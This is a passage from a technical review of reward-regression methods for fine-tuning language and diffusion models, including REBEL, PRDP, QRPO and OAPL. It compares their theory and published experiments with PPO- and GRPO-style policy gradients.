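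Song and colleagues propose a compromise, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels, so there is no reward model to train. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO's, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69 for DPO. Since the fresh samples carry no information about quality, the gain supports the idea that part of DPO's weakness comes from training without measuring which responses the policy has made more likely. HyPO still won fewer comparisons than PPO had in an earlier study with a similar set-up, and unlike DPO it has to generate text during training.

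## Theory of regression on reward differences

DPO uses only which of two responses people preferred. Reward regression also uses how far apart their scores are, so it needs a reward model or another scorer, such as a program that checks answers. The score difference gives each pair a finite target, so minimizing the loss does not push the margin between the responses up without limit.

### Deriving the REBEL loss

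REBEL trains in rounds. Let old(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y at the start of a round. The round aims to maximise

average reward − beta × KL divergence from the old policy.

This is the pipeline's usual objective with the old policy in place of the original reference model, so the optimum has the same form:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

As in the derivation of DPO, taking logarithms and subtracting the result for a second response to the same prompt cancels Z:

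beta × [ log(new(y₁)/old(y₁)) − log(new(y₂)/old(y₂)) ] = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair of responses is the optimum. Gao and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum and square the difference between the two sides:

( beta × [ log(π(y₁)/old(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/old(y₂)) ] − [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] )².

In the three-response example, B has a reward of 2 and A has a reward of 1, so the target gap is 1. With beta = 1 and the reference model as the old policy, the untrained policy predicts a gap of 0 and has a loss of 1. At the optimum, the predicted gap is 1 and the loss is 0. IPO's loss has the same squared form, but its target is the same constant for every pair, whereas REBEL's target shrinks towards zero when two responses have nearly equal rewards.

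In each round, the software samples a batch of prompts and two responses to each. The first response comes from the current policy and the second from a base distribution, which is either the same policy or an existing dataset. The reward model scores both responses, and the software stores their log-probabilities under the current policy. Gradient descent then reduces the squared loss on this batch, and the next round starts from the updated policy. The algorithm uses no value network or clipping.

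The old policy changes each round, so the effects compound. After t exact rounds, each response's probability is proportional to ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)/beta). In the example, two rounds at beta = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, which is the optimum of the original objective at beta = 0.5. After five rounds, B has a probability of 0.99. REBEL's beta therefore sets how fast the policy moves but doesn't by itself limit how far it ends up from the reference model. If the reward model overrates B, enough rounds will concentrate the policy on B at any beta. Developers can restore the limit by subtracting gamma × log(old(y)/ref(y)) from each reward. If gamma is no larger than beta, exact rounds then converge to the optimum of the original objective with gamma in place of beta.

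### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Because the loss depends only on differences between two responses, it does not constrain the probability of responses missing from the data, as in DPO. If the data contain only the pair A and B, a policy that almost always produces a third response, C, can have zero loss.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Loss on B and A | Loss on B and C | Loss on A and C | Average over pairs sampled from the reference model |
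|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Optimum: 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifted policy: 0.001, 0.00163, 0.99737 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 25 |

The drifted policy raises B relative to A by a factor of e, so its predicted gap equals the target of 1. The size of the reward gap does not help, because it contains no information about C.

Fresh sampling closes the gap, as it does for DPO, because pairs that include C give the drifted policy a very large loss. The correction also has to come before the policy produces almost nothing but C, as with DPO.

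Gao and colleagues build this into their theory by requiring one response of each pair to come from the current policy. Otherwise, their guarantee must include a factor for how poorly the sampling distribution covers that policy. They also tried a variant that draws five responses and trains on the best and the worst, which widens the reward gap. They point out that the worst-of-five distribution still covers the current policy. However, the coverage can be poor. In the example, B is the worst of five only if all five responses are B, which happens 0.24% of the time. B is therefore 123 times rarer among the worst responses than among ordinary samples.

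*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same regression for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. The probability of a finished image is an intractable integral, so PRDP uses the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps. The rest of the derivation is the same, and Deng and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. Unlike REBEL, PRDP always measures log-ratios against the original pretrained model, so its beta still controls how far the final policy is from that model. PRDP samples from a snapshot of the policy, renewed after a fixed number of updates, and trains on every pair in the batch.

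PRDP's main addition is a form of clipping called proximal updates. Without it, training was unstable and the images soon turned into noise, probably because the updates were too large. A squared loss with the right minimum can therefore still produce destructive steps during training. PRDP computes the squared loss with and without a limit on how much each log-probability's change since the snapshot can count, and uses the larger value. Suppose the limit is 0.2, beta is 1, the target is 1 and the snapshot is the reference model. Once B's log-probability has risen by 0.2 and A's has fallen by 0.2, the clipped prediction stays at 0.4 and the clipped loss at 0.36. Moving closer to the target no longer lowers the loss, so training on this pair stops until the next snapshot. If a large step takes the unclipped prediction past 1.6, the unclipped loss becomes the larger one and moves the policy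 back toward the target. PPO's clipping does not provide this correction when a response with a positive advantage becomes too likely.

### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

If REBEL solves each regression exactly for every possible response, it becomes mirror descent, a classical optimisation method. Each round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(y)/beta) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average reward never falls, and the KL divergence between successive policies stays bounded if the rewards are bounded.

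The number of rounds needed depends little on how many responses are possible. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit of beta × log(C)/t on the shortfall from the highest possible reward after t exact rounds, where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. In the example, B has a probability of 0.3, so C is 3.3. At beta = 1, the shortfall after one, two and three rounds is 0.47, 0.20 and 0.08, below the formula's limits of 1.20, 0.60 and 0.40.

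Updating every response separately is infeasible in a language model, so practical methods adjust shared parameters. An ordinary policy gradient treats a unit change in any parameter as equally large. The natural policy gradient uses the Fisher information matrix to measure how much each change alters the policy's output distribution, and rescales the step accordingly. The matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries.

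Gao and colleagues prove that a natural policy gradient update is one Gauss–Newton step on the REBEL loss. The step replaces the regression's predictions with linear approximations around the current parameters and solves the resulting least-squares problem exactly, so it solves REBEL's regression only approximately.

In the small policy with one adjustable number per response, an ordinary policy-gradient step changes the numbers for A, B and C in proportion to −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22, which are the advantages (−0.1, 0.9 and −1.1) multiplied by each response's probability. The natural gradient changes the numbers in proportion to the advantages themselves, so a rare response's number changes as much as that of a common response with the same reward. For this policy the log-ratios are exactly linear in the parameters, so one Gauss–Newton step solves the regression, and REBEL, the natural policy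 gradient and mirror descent give the same update. In a deep network their updates are only approximately the same. REBEL avoids the Fisher matrix by running an ordinary optimiser on the squared loss, so it behaves like the natural gradient only to the extent that the optimiser solves the regression.

### What the regret bound assumes

Exact solutions for every response are out of reach, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee with a weaker condition. Suppose that in each of T rounds the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps is at most ε, averaged over the kinds of pairs used in training. Then at least one of the policies produced along the way falls short of any comparison policy by at most about

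√(1/T) + √(C × ε),

up to constant factors. Here C is the base distribution's coverage of the comparison policy. The first term falls as training goes on. The second does not depend on the number of rounds and reflects what the regression got wrong, magnified by poor coverage.

The theory depends mostly on the assumption about ε, which turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning by supposing that the supervised learning succeeds in every round. Gao and colleagues consider this reasonable because a large transformer can represent very varied policies, and they report that the regressions fit well in their experiments. But a few gradient steps may not find a good fit even if the model can represent one, and the fit must also carry over to prompts and responses outside the batch.

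Coverage determines how accurate the fit has to be. With the ratio of about 17,000 from the earlier 200-token example, and ignoring the constants, the typical error in the predicted reward gap would have to be less than 0.0008 to keep the second term below 0.1. This is a worst case, like the coverage bounds for DPO and online training, and real errors may not fall on the responses where they do the most harm.

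The theorem is also incomplete for the version that draws both responses from the current policy. In that version, the base distribution changes every round, and C grows if the policy stops producing good responses. Huang and colleagues observe that the original analysis assumes coverage in this case without proving it.

### Regression on single responses

Pairs exist only to cancel Z. If its value were known, each response could be trained on its own with the loss

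( beta × log(π(y)/old(y)) − r(y) + beta × log Z )².

This would also remove the blind spot in the small example. At beta = 1, beta × log Z is 1.33, so A's log-probability should change by −0.33 and B's by 0.67. Meeting both targets fixes their probabilities at 0.36 and 0.59, which leaves only 5% for C even if C never appears in the data. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, make a similar argument for absolute rewards. A loss on pairs can fall while both responses lose probability, but fixed targets specify what each probability should be.

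An error in Z weakens this protection. If the estimate of beta × log Z is 0.1 too high, both targets are 0.1 too low, and the share left for C grows from 5% to 14%.

Z is the average of exp(r/beta) over responses from the model that anchors the KL penalty. It is hard to estimate by sampling because a few very high rewards can dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and beta = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

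Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z is known in advance. It replaces a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. The average of exp(q/beta) over that interval is

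Z = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1).

At beta = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and its logarithm is 7.7. The target change in log-probability is q/beta minus 7.7, which is +2.3 for the best responses and −2.7 for a median one. The optimum makes the best responses about ten times as likely and raises the probability of only those above the 77th percentile. Before training, the software samples several responses per prompt from the reference model and scores them to estimate the quantiles. Training can then use a fixed dataset or fresh samples.

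Quantiles discard the size of the reward differences. If all the answers to a prompt are almost equally good, the best still has a target of +2.3, so QRPO can amplify small errors in the reward model, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is also the same for every prompt (1.3 at beta = 0.1). This makes the effect of beta predictable, but the policy moves just as far on prompts where there is little to gain. Matrenok and colleagues also allow transformations of the quantile that change the shape of the reward and still have a known Z.

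The formula fails when there are only a few possible scores. In the three-response example, the quantiles of C, A and B are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. At beta = 1, the true Z is 2.07, but the formula gives 1.72. The resulting target probabilities would add up to 1.2 instead of 1. For such rewards, QRPO estimates the average directly.

A*PO and OAPL keep the original rewards and estimate beta × log Z, which their developers call the optimal value, from a group of samples:

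value = beta × log( average of exp(reward/beta) over the group ).

If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average of exp(reward) at beta = 1 is (6 + 2e)/8 = 1.43. Its logarithm gives an estimate of 0.357, compared with a mean reward of 0.25. The estimate approaches the mean as beta grows and the best reward in the group as beta falls to zero. At beta = 1, correct answers have a target of 1 − 0.357 = 0.643 and wrong ones −0.357. Meeting these targets raises the share of correct answers from 25% to 47.5%.

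Using the mean as the baseline, as the Kimi developers did, gives targets of 0.75 and −0.25. No policy can meet both, because the probabilities would add up to 1.11. The policy with the smallest squared error gives 45% correct answers, slightly below the true optimum. At beta = 0.1, it gives 94.5%, while the optimum is above 99.9%. Huang and colleagues show that the mean baseline amounts to an extra penalty for moving away from the old policy.

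*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) describes A*PO as an on-policy method with a fixed reference model. The paper's method, OAPL, uses the same squared loss but takes the log-ratio against the lagged copy of the policy that generates the text. The generator and trainer run in parallel and synchronise their parameters only after a set number of updates, when the software also discards the stored samples. Every sample in a batch therefore comes from the same policy that anchors the KL penalty. The loss uses the probabilities the generator computed, so it also accounts for rounding differences between the generator and the trainer. In principle, stale samples need no correction, because with the exact value the same policy minimises the loss wherever the responses come from, provided they cover what that policy would produce.

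OAPL is unbiased only if the value is exact, though Ritter and colleagues describe it as unbiased. Huang and colleagues point out that the group estimate of the value is biased for any finite group. With a true success rate of 25% and beta = 0.1, the correct value is 0.86, but one in ten groups of eight answers contains no correct answer and yields an estimate of 0. All eight targets are then zero, so the batch provides no signal for that prompt, though a group-mean policy gradient would get none either. OAPL also has no KL penalty towards the original model, so repeated synchronisation can move the policy far from it, as in REBEL.

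### How regression differs from a policy gradient

Regression and policy gradients are the same at the first step, although papers on these methods usually present regression as an alternative. Before any update, REBEL's predicted reward gap between two responses is zero, so a gradient step on its loss raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the reward difference. RLOO with two samples makes the same update, apart from a constant factor.

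*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a general formula for the later steps. Policy-gradient training and reward regression start from the same objective, the average reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the model that generated the samples. On those samples, the policy gradient equals the regression gradient with each response's term multiplied by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. If a response has become three times as likely since sampling, it counts three times as much in the policy gradient, while its weight in the regression stays the same. These ratios can be very large for long responses, which is why PPO clips them and why regression looks attractive for stale data.

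A drawback of leaving out the ratio is that regression weights each response by how often the sampler produced it. A response that the sampler generates once in 10,000 samples has a weight of 0.0001, even if the current policy generates it half the time. If the network can represent the exact optimum and the samples cover it, the weighting does not matter, because every error is zero at the optimum. Otherwise, as Zhang notes, the two methods can have different best policies.

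The overlap with GRPO is even closer. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study an update that uses stale samples without any ratios. It subtracts a KL penalty from each reward and uses the group's average penalised reward as the baseline. They prove that this update is the gradient of a squared loss, up to a constant. The loss is the variance, across responses to the same prompt, of

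r(y) − beta × log(π(y)/ref(y)).

At the optimum, this expression equals beta × log Z for every response, so its variance is zero. In the example with beta = 1, it is 1.33 for A, B and C. For the untrained policy, the expression equals the rewards 1, 2 and 0, which have a variance of 0.49 under the reference model. The average REBEL loss over sampled pairs was 0.98, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is always twice the variance. GRPO therefore performs the same regression as REBEL if it includes the KL penalty in the reward and omits clipping, ratios and division by the standard deviation, provided that REBEL takes both responses from the sampler and uses the reference model as the anchor.

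Cao and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class, only two kinds of update on stale data keep the policy at the optimum once training reaches it. The first weights each response by its full probability ratio, which becomes extremely noisy for long responses. The second uses a KL penalty with a baseline that equals the optimal value once the policy is optimal, as the group average does.

Suppose training uses neither, and a fixed sampler produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The rewards are still 1, 2 and 0, so the mean reward is 0.92. An unweighted policy gradient with this baseline and no KL penalty raises A's number by 0.072 per unit of step size and B's by only 0.011, at every step and whatever the current policy is. The policy ends up always producing A, although B has twice the reward. Large training runs refresh their samples long before that, but every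 stale batch still pushes the policy towards responses that the sampler already produces often.

Even on the correct route, Cao and colleagues' first guarantee holds only if the data cover every policy that training could choose, much like the global coverage that DPO's guarantee requires. Lowering the baseline by a small δ relaxes this requirement. It gives every sampled response an extra upward push of size δ, which is the same as adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the sampler's responses with weight δ, so the loss penalises policies that move away from the data. If δ shrinks as the dataset grows, the trained policy can compete with any policy the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. The proof needs bounded log-ratios and a policy class that contains certain blends of its members, and neither condition is guaranteed for a real network. It also applies only when the response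 so far determines the next state, as in plain text generation but not with tools that return random results.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Policy gradients and regression can still behave very differently over a whole run. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are now 0.9, 1 and 0, and their probabilities are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. B is the best response, but an ordinary policy-gradient step of size 1 lowers its probability from 5% to 4.7%. The average reward still rises from 0.68 to 0.73, because probability moves from C to A, which is common and nearly as good as B. An exact REBEL round at beta = 1 raises B's probability to 6.4%. Mirror descent never makes the best response less likely, because no other response has a larger multiplier.

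Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become severe. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, first drives the probability of that response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Its gradient then nearly vanishes, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the required accuracy becomes stricter. They call this coverage collapse. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor parameter sharing causes the collapse.

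A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to come close to the best reward, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become extremely rare. The remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset its reference to the latest policy. Each stage then makes a small, comparatively easy improvement, and these improvements add up.

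REBEL has such resets built in, since each round updates the old policy, and OAPL resets its reference whenever it synchronises. Policy-gradient methods can use resets too, and in the theory of Huang and colleagues, the reset matters more than the choice between a squared loss and a policy gradient. For a simplified class of policies with fixed features, they prove that the number of gradient steps needed grows as 1/(shortfall)³ both for REBEL with both responses drawn from the current policy and for a version of PPO with resets and no clipping. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the bound by 8 for either method, and by about 11 for regression with a mean baseline.

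A*PO and online versions of DPO keep a fixed reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the objective in their counterexample. This is plausible but unproven, because training on two losses with the same optimum can approach it along different paths, and the theorem covers the path taken by REINFORCE.

Resets also have a drawback when the reward comes from a learned model. The guarantees concern convergence to the highest-scoring responses, and a policy free to move far from its starting point can reach responses that the reward model overrates. When the reward comes from a maths checker that is rarely wrong, this freedom is mostly an advantage.

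The guarantees also require each stage to be solved very accurately. With six attempts per best response and ten stages, the general theorem allows a KL divergence of only about 0.000008 between the policy at the end of a stage and that stage's exact optimum. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps before drawing new samples and often omit the KL penalty. After a single step, REBEL has done no more than RLOO would have with the same two responses.

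## Experiments on training collapse and stale samples

The guarantees for regression assume that training reaches an exact optimum. Real runs usually stop well short of that, so experiments are needed to find out whether training collapses. Developers of regression methods ran most of the relevant experiments, and they chose the settings for competing methods as well as their own. These experiments can show that a method trains without collapsing in a particular set-up, but not that a well-tuned competing method would collapse there.

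### Policy gradients on 100,000 prompts

The clearest failure of a policy gradient in these papers comes from image generation, so it bears on language models only indirectly. Deng and colleagues compared PRDP with DDPO, a PPO-style method for diffusion models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each method to raise its scores from HPSv2 and PickScore, two reward models that reflect people's preferences between images. With 45 prompts such as "A painting of a squirrel", both methods raised the average HPSv2 score, from 0.286 to 0.340 with DDPO and to 0.347 with PRDP.

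When trained on more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO broke down and produced irrelevant images or plain noise. Its HPSv2 score on training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246, while PRDP raised the score to 0.318 and did about as well on prompts it had not trained on. The PickScore results were less uniform, since DDPO ended slightly above the original model on two of the six prompt sets.

The likely cause is DDPO's baseline. DDPO keeps a record of earlier rewards for each prompt and subtracts their average from each new reward. In the large run it drew 512 prompts per epoch for 1,000 epochs, so each prompt came up only about five times. That is too few for a reliable average, and DDPO used the average over all prompts instead.

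Suppose images for an easy prompt score 0.32 or 0.30, and images for a hard prompt score 0.22 or 0.20. Measured against the overall average of 0.26, the worse image for the easy prompt gets an advantage of +0.04 and the better image for the hard prompt gets −0.04. Measured against their own prompt's average, they would get −0.01 and +0.01. These errors cancel over many samples, but with few images per prompt they outweigh the useful signal. When Deng and colleagues turned off the per-prompt averages in the 45-prompt test, DDPO became unstable there too.

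The experiment is therefore good evidence against a shared baseline, but weak evidence against policy gradients in general. PRDP also scored 512 images per epoch, but it drew eight images for each of 64 prompts. Subtracting the rewards of two images for the same prompt removes that prompt's average, and RLOO and GRPO get the same benefit from their groups of responses. DDPO would also have had a usable baseline with eight images per prompt, but the comparison does not include that version.

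Regression alone did not keep training stable. Without clipping, PRDP and DDPO were both unstable, whether trained on 45 prompts or 100,000. With clipping, both were stable on 45 prompts, but only PRDP was stable on 100,000. The large-scale result is puzzling because Deng and colleagues list only one gradient update per snapshot of the policy in that run, and clipping should have no effect on a first update. Rounding may explain it, since the clipping limit was only 0.0001 per denoising step and small numerical differences between sampling and training could exceed that. PRDP also needed different settings at the two scales. The large HPSv2 and PickScore runs used a clipping range 100 times as wide and a KL weight one tenth as large as the small runs.

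Fresh samples improved training considerably. Deng and colleagues trained one version offline, on 51,200 images from the original model, and another online, on the same number of images drawn from the policy as it learned. The online version matched the offline one's final score after about a tenth of its training and kept improving. This fits the coverage argument, since few images from the original model resemble what a much better policy would produce.

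A model can still lose quality even if its training doesn't collapse, though. In another test, the reward was an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, learned to draw similar images for every prompt. PRDP did the same with a weak KL penalty (beta = 0.1) and scored even higher, but with a strong one (beta = 10) it improved the images and still drew the requested animals. The difference came from the strength of the penalty, and regression with a weak penalty exploited the reward at least as much as the policy gradient did.

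### Seeds and settings in summarisation

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on language models with TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, each with a reward model of the same size, and used GPT-4 to choose between the policy's summary and the human one for each of 600 test posts. The results for the two smaller models are averages over three random seeds.

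| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% | – | 28.2% | – |
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

REBEL beat PPO by 3.4 and 2.8 points, each about three times the standard error across seeds. These leads are probably real for these settings, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the error. REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model, so part of its lead may come from a looser limit on movement. When Gao and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence during training, the two methods reached similar values of both towards the end.

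PPO did not appear less stable than REBEL in these runs. The standard deviation of PPO's win rate across seeds was 1.42 points for the smaller model and 1.30 for the larger, compared with 1.35 and 1.32 for REBEL. Both methods completed training but differed in the quality of their results.

At 6.9B parameters, REBEL's lead almost disappears. REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons, RLOO with four samples per prompt won 77.9%, and PPO won 77.6%. Gao and colleagues did not run RLOO or PPO themselves at this size. They took the RLOO figure from Ahmadian and colleagues and the PPO figure from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by Shengyi Huang and colleagues (2024). Differences of half a point between separately run experiments mean little, but the results do suggest that a well-implemented policy gradient can match REBEL on this task.

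Iterative DPO is a closer comparison because, like REBEL, it samples two fresh summaries from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. However, it uses only which summary scored higher, not by how much. REBEL beat it by about 8 points at 1.4B and 7 at 2.8B, which suggests that the size of the reward gap carries useful information. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, since iterative DPO used beta = 0.05 and REBEL used beta = 1, and beta has a different effect in the two losses.

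A reward curve is not enough to judge a run. At 2.8B, offline DPO had a slightly higher average reward score than PPO (2.40 versus 2.37), but its win rate was almost 14 points lower and its KL divergence was more than twice as high.

REBEL was also sensitive to its main setting, η (equal to 1/beta), which Gao and colleagues varied on the 2.8B model.

| η | Equivalent beta | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
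| 0.3 | 3.3 | 55.5% | 10.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 59.9% | 14.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 70.2% | 29.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 16.9 |

PPO's win rate of 67.4% is higher than REBEL's at three of the four values. The paper lists only one PPO configuration, which is based on public code and sets lambda to 0.95. Ahmadian and colleagues found that training reward was highest at lambda = 1, although they used a different model and dataset. Changing one setting moved REBEL's win rate by 15 points, so tuning PPO might have closed its 3-point gap to REBEL's best result.

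The last row of the table is also strange, because a smaller beta should let the policy move faster, yet KL divergence fell from 29.0 to 16.9. The paper gives no spread across seeds for these extra runs, so the drop may be noise or an interaction with the optimiser. Either way, the best value of η is hard to predict from the theory. Gao and colleagues recommend starting at 1.

Gao and colleagues tried several batch sizes and learning rates in their image-generation test. REBEL learned faster at first than a PPO-style baseline without a value network, but both ended up with about the same reward.

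### Repeated rounds on Llama-3-8B

The theory predicts that further rounds of regression will keep raising the reward. Gao and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the best-and-worst-of-five variant of REBEL, and generated fresh answers to every prompt in the dataset before each round. They also trained a DPO model on the same data as the first round.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
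|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

AlpacaEval compares the model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, and its length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard draws its questions from crowdsourced data, and MT-Bench has GPT-4 score answers to 80 open-ended questions. After the first round, AlpacaEval scores rose slightly and then levelled off, while Arena-Hard scores lost more than a third of their earlier gain. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training set. Performance did not collapse, but a developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would have kept the second-round model and missed the decline on Arena-Hard.

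The settings of this experiment are far from those in the theory. Round 1 used η = 1,000,000 (beta = 0.000001), so a reward gap of only 0.01 would require the better answer's log-probability to rise by 10,000 relative to the worse one's, which no run approaches. The squared loss therefore pushes on every pair in proportion to its reward gap, and the push barely weakens during training, much as with a policy gradient on a fixed batch. The finite target is supposed to distinguish regression from DPO, but it was out of reach in this round, and the learning rate and the single pass over the data limited how far the policy moved.

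By round 3, beta had risen to 0.01, so the same gap gave a target of 1. Scores did not recover under this much tighter limit. The limit applied only to movement within the round, because the Llama runs had no penalty for distance from the original model.

In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained the 7B model OpenChat-3.5 with REBEL, using the same η of 1 as in the summarisation runs. They compared the result with Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a published model trained from the same base with a method called APA. The REBEL model scored higher on MT-Bench (8.06 against 7.43) and length-controlled AlpacaEval (17.3 against 14.7), but lower on AlpacaEval without the length correction (12.8 against 14.2).

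### Regression on a fixed dataset

QRPO, which fits single responses to quantile rewards, can train entirely on data collected beforehand. Matrenok and colleagues compared it with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, running each method in more than 200 combinations of model, dataset, hyperparameters and type of data. The other methods got as large a search as QRPO, which makes the comparison fairer than most. QRPO had the best reward and AlpacaEval scores.

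They also trained an 8B Llama model on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes.

| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points, more than the reported spread of either method. More surprisingly, DPO beat REBEL by 4 points, although REBEL trains on the size of the score difference between two programs and DPO trains only on which one scored higher. Gao and colleagues found the reverse on summaries and chat. One difference is that Matrenok and colleagues treat REBEL as a single regression against a fixed reference model, without the fresh samples and repeated updates of the original algorithm. Their result is evidence against regression on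 reward differences in that restricted form, but it doesn't test the full algorithm.

DPO and SimPO produced policies biased towards long answers, while QRPO and REBEL, which use the reward directly, did not. SimPO's loss averages over tokens to prevent this bias, and it did shorten answers in absolute terms, but the bias remained. A plausible reason is that a binary label counts a slight advantage for a longer answer as a full win, while a numerical reward preserves the size of the advantage.

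The benchmark scores are consistent with Matrenok and colleagues' argument for fixed targets, but they do not directly measure whether such targets keep long training runs stable. The comparison also omits PPO and GRPO, so it cannot show whether regression is more stable than a policy gradient.

### OAPL with samples hundreds of updates old

Regression has its strongest theoretical case when samples are stale, because it does not need the probability ratios that become noisy for long answers. Ritter and colleagues tested this with OAPL on competition mathematics, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. OAPL copied the trained parameters to the text generator once every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline could use samples at most one update old, and it weighted tokens to correct for differences between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities.

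OAPL was more accurate on problems from the AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competitions, even though its samples were much staler. Its accuracy also rose more steadily over three runs. Another run that copied the parameters only every 100 updates also stayed stable. The bar charts of final results show each run's highest accuracy, which hides any later decline, so the training curves are better evidence of stability.

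GRPO's entropy collapsed, but OAPL's did not. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers, and it matters most when a user can sample several. Suppose one model always solves half of all problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on each attempt at any problem. Both average 50% on the first attempt, but with ten attempts per problem, the first still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%. On average, OAPL kept its lead over GRPO as the number of attempts grew to 256, except on BRUMO, where both methods were already above 90% with 64 attempts.

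Ritter and colleagues attribute this to the infrequent copying and the KL penalty towards the generator, but the penalty was weak in practice. They used separate betas for estimating the value and for the squared loss, and of the pairs they tried, 1 for the value and 0.001 for the loss worked best. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.643, and dividing by 0.001 gives a target rise of 643 in log-probability. Correct answers already have a quarter of the total probability, so they can become at most four times as likely, which is a rise of 1.4 in log-probability.

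As in the first Llama round, the regression therefore cannot come close to its targets on average. The squared term still slows further change in a response's log-probability once it has moved by hundreds, which is possible in answers of up to 16,384 tokens. But the proof that the KL-penalised optimum minimises the loss, wherever the samples come from, does not apply when the two betas differ. The success of these runs is evidence that the recipe works, but weaker evidence that the theory explains why.

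The tuning also favoured OAPL somewhat. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of its two betas, while their paper lists one configuration for GRPO. They did not tune the optimiser for either method.

The code-generation test used much staler samples. Ritter and colleagues had a 14B model write eight solutions to each problem in the training set of DeepCoder, a public coding model. They dropped problems with no correct solution and trained for one pass, about 400 updates, without generating new samples. The updated model then wrote solutions to 4,000 problems, and they trained on those solutions for four passes. At the listed batch size, this second stage comes to about 500 updates on one fixed set of samples.

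On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model trained from the same base with GRPO and several added heuristics. OAPL used about 200,000 generated solutions and DeepCoder about 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's early solutions had a shorter length limit, and counting those as half brings its total to about 580,000.

That is strong evidence that OAPL can tolerate very stale data. It is weaker evidence on efficiency, because the 650,000 samples were what one GRPO run used, and it may have needed fewer. Ritter and colleagues also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured. For OAPL, they reported the best of four checkpoints on the test problems. They did not train GRPO on samples 400 updates old, so the experiment does not show how GRPO would have performed with such stale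 data.

Both tasks have rewards that a program can check. The experiments therefore do not show whether OAPL, which has no penalty for moving away from the original model, would drift towards answers that a learned reward model overrates.

### Repairs on the policy-gradient side

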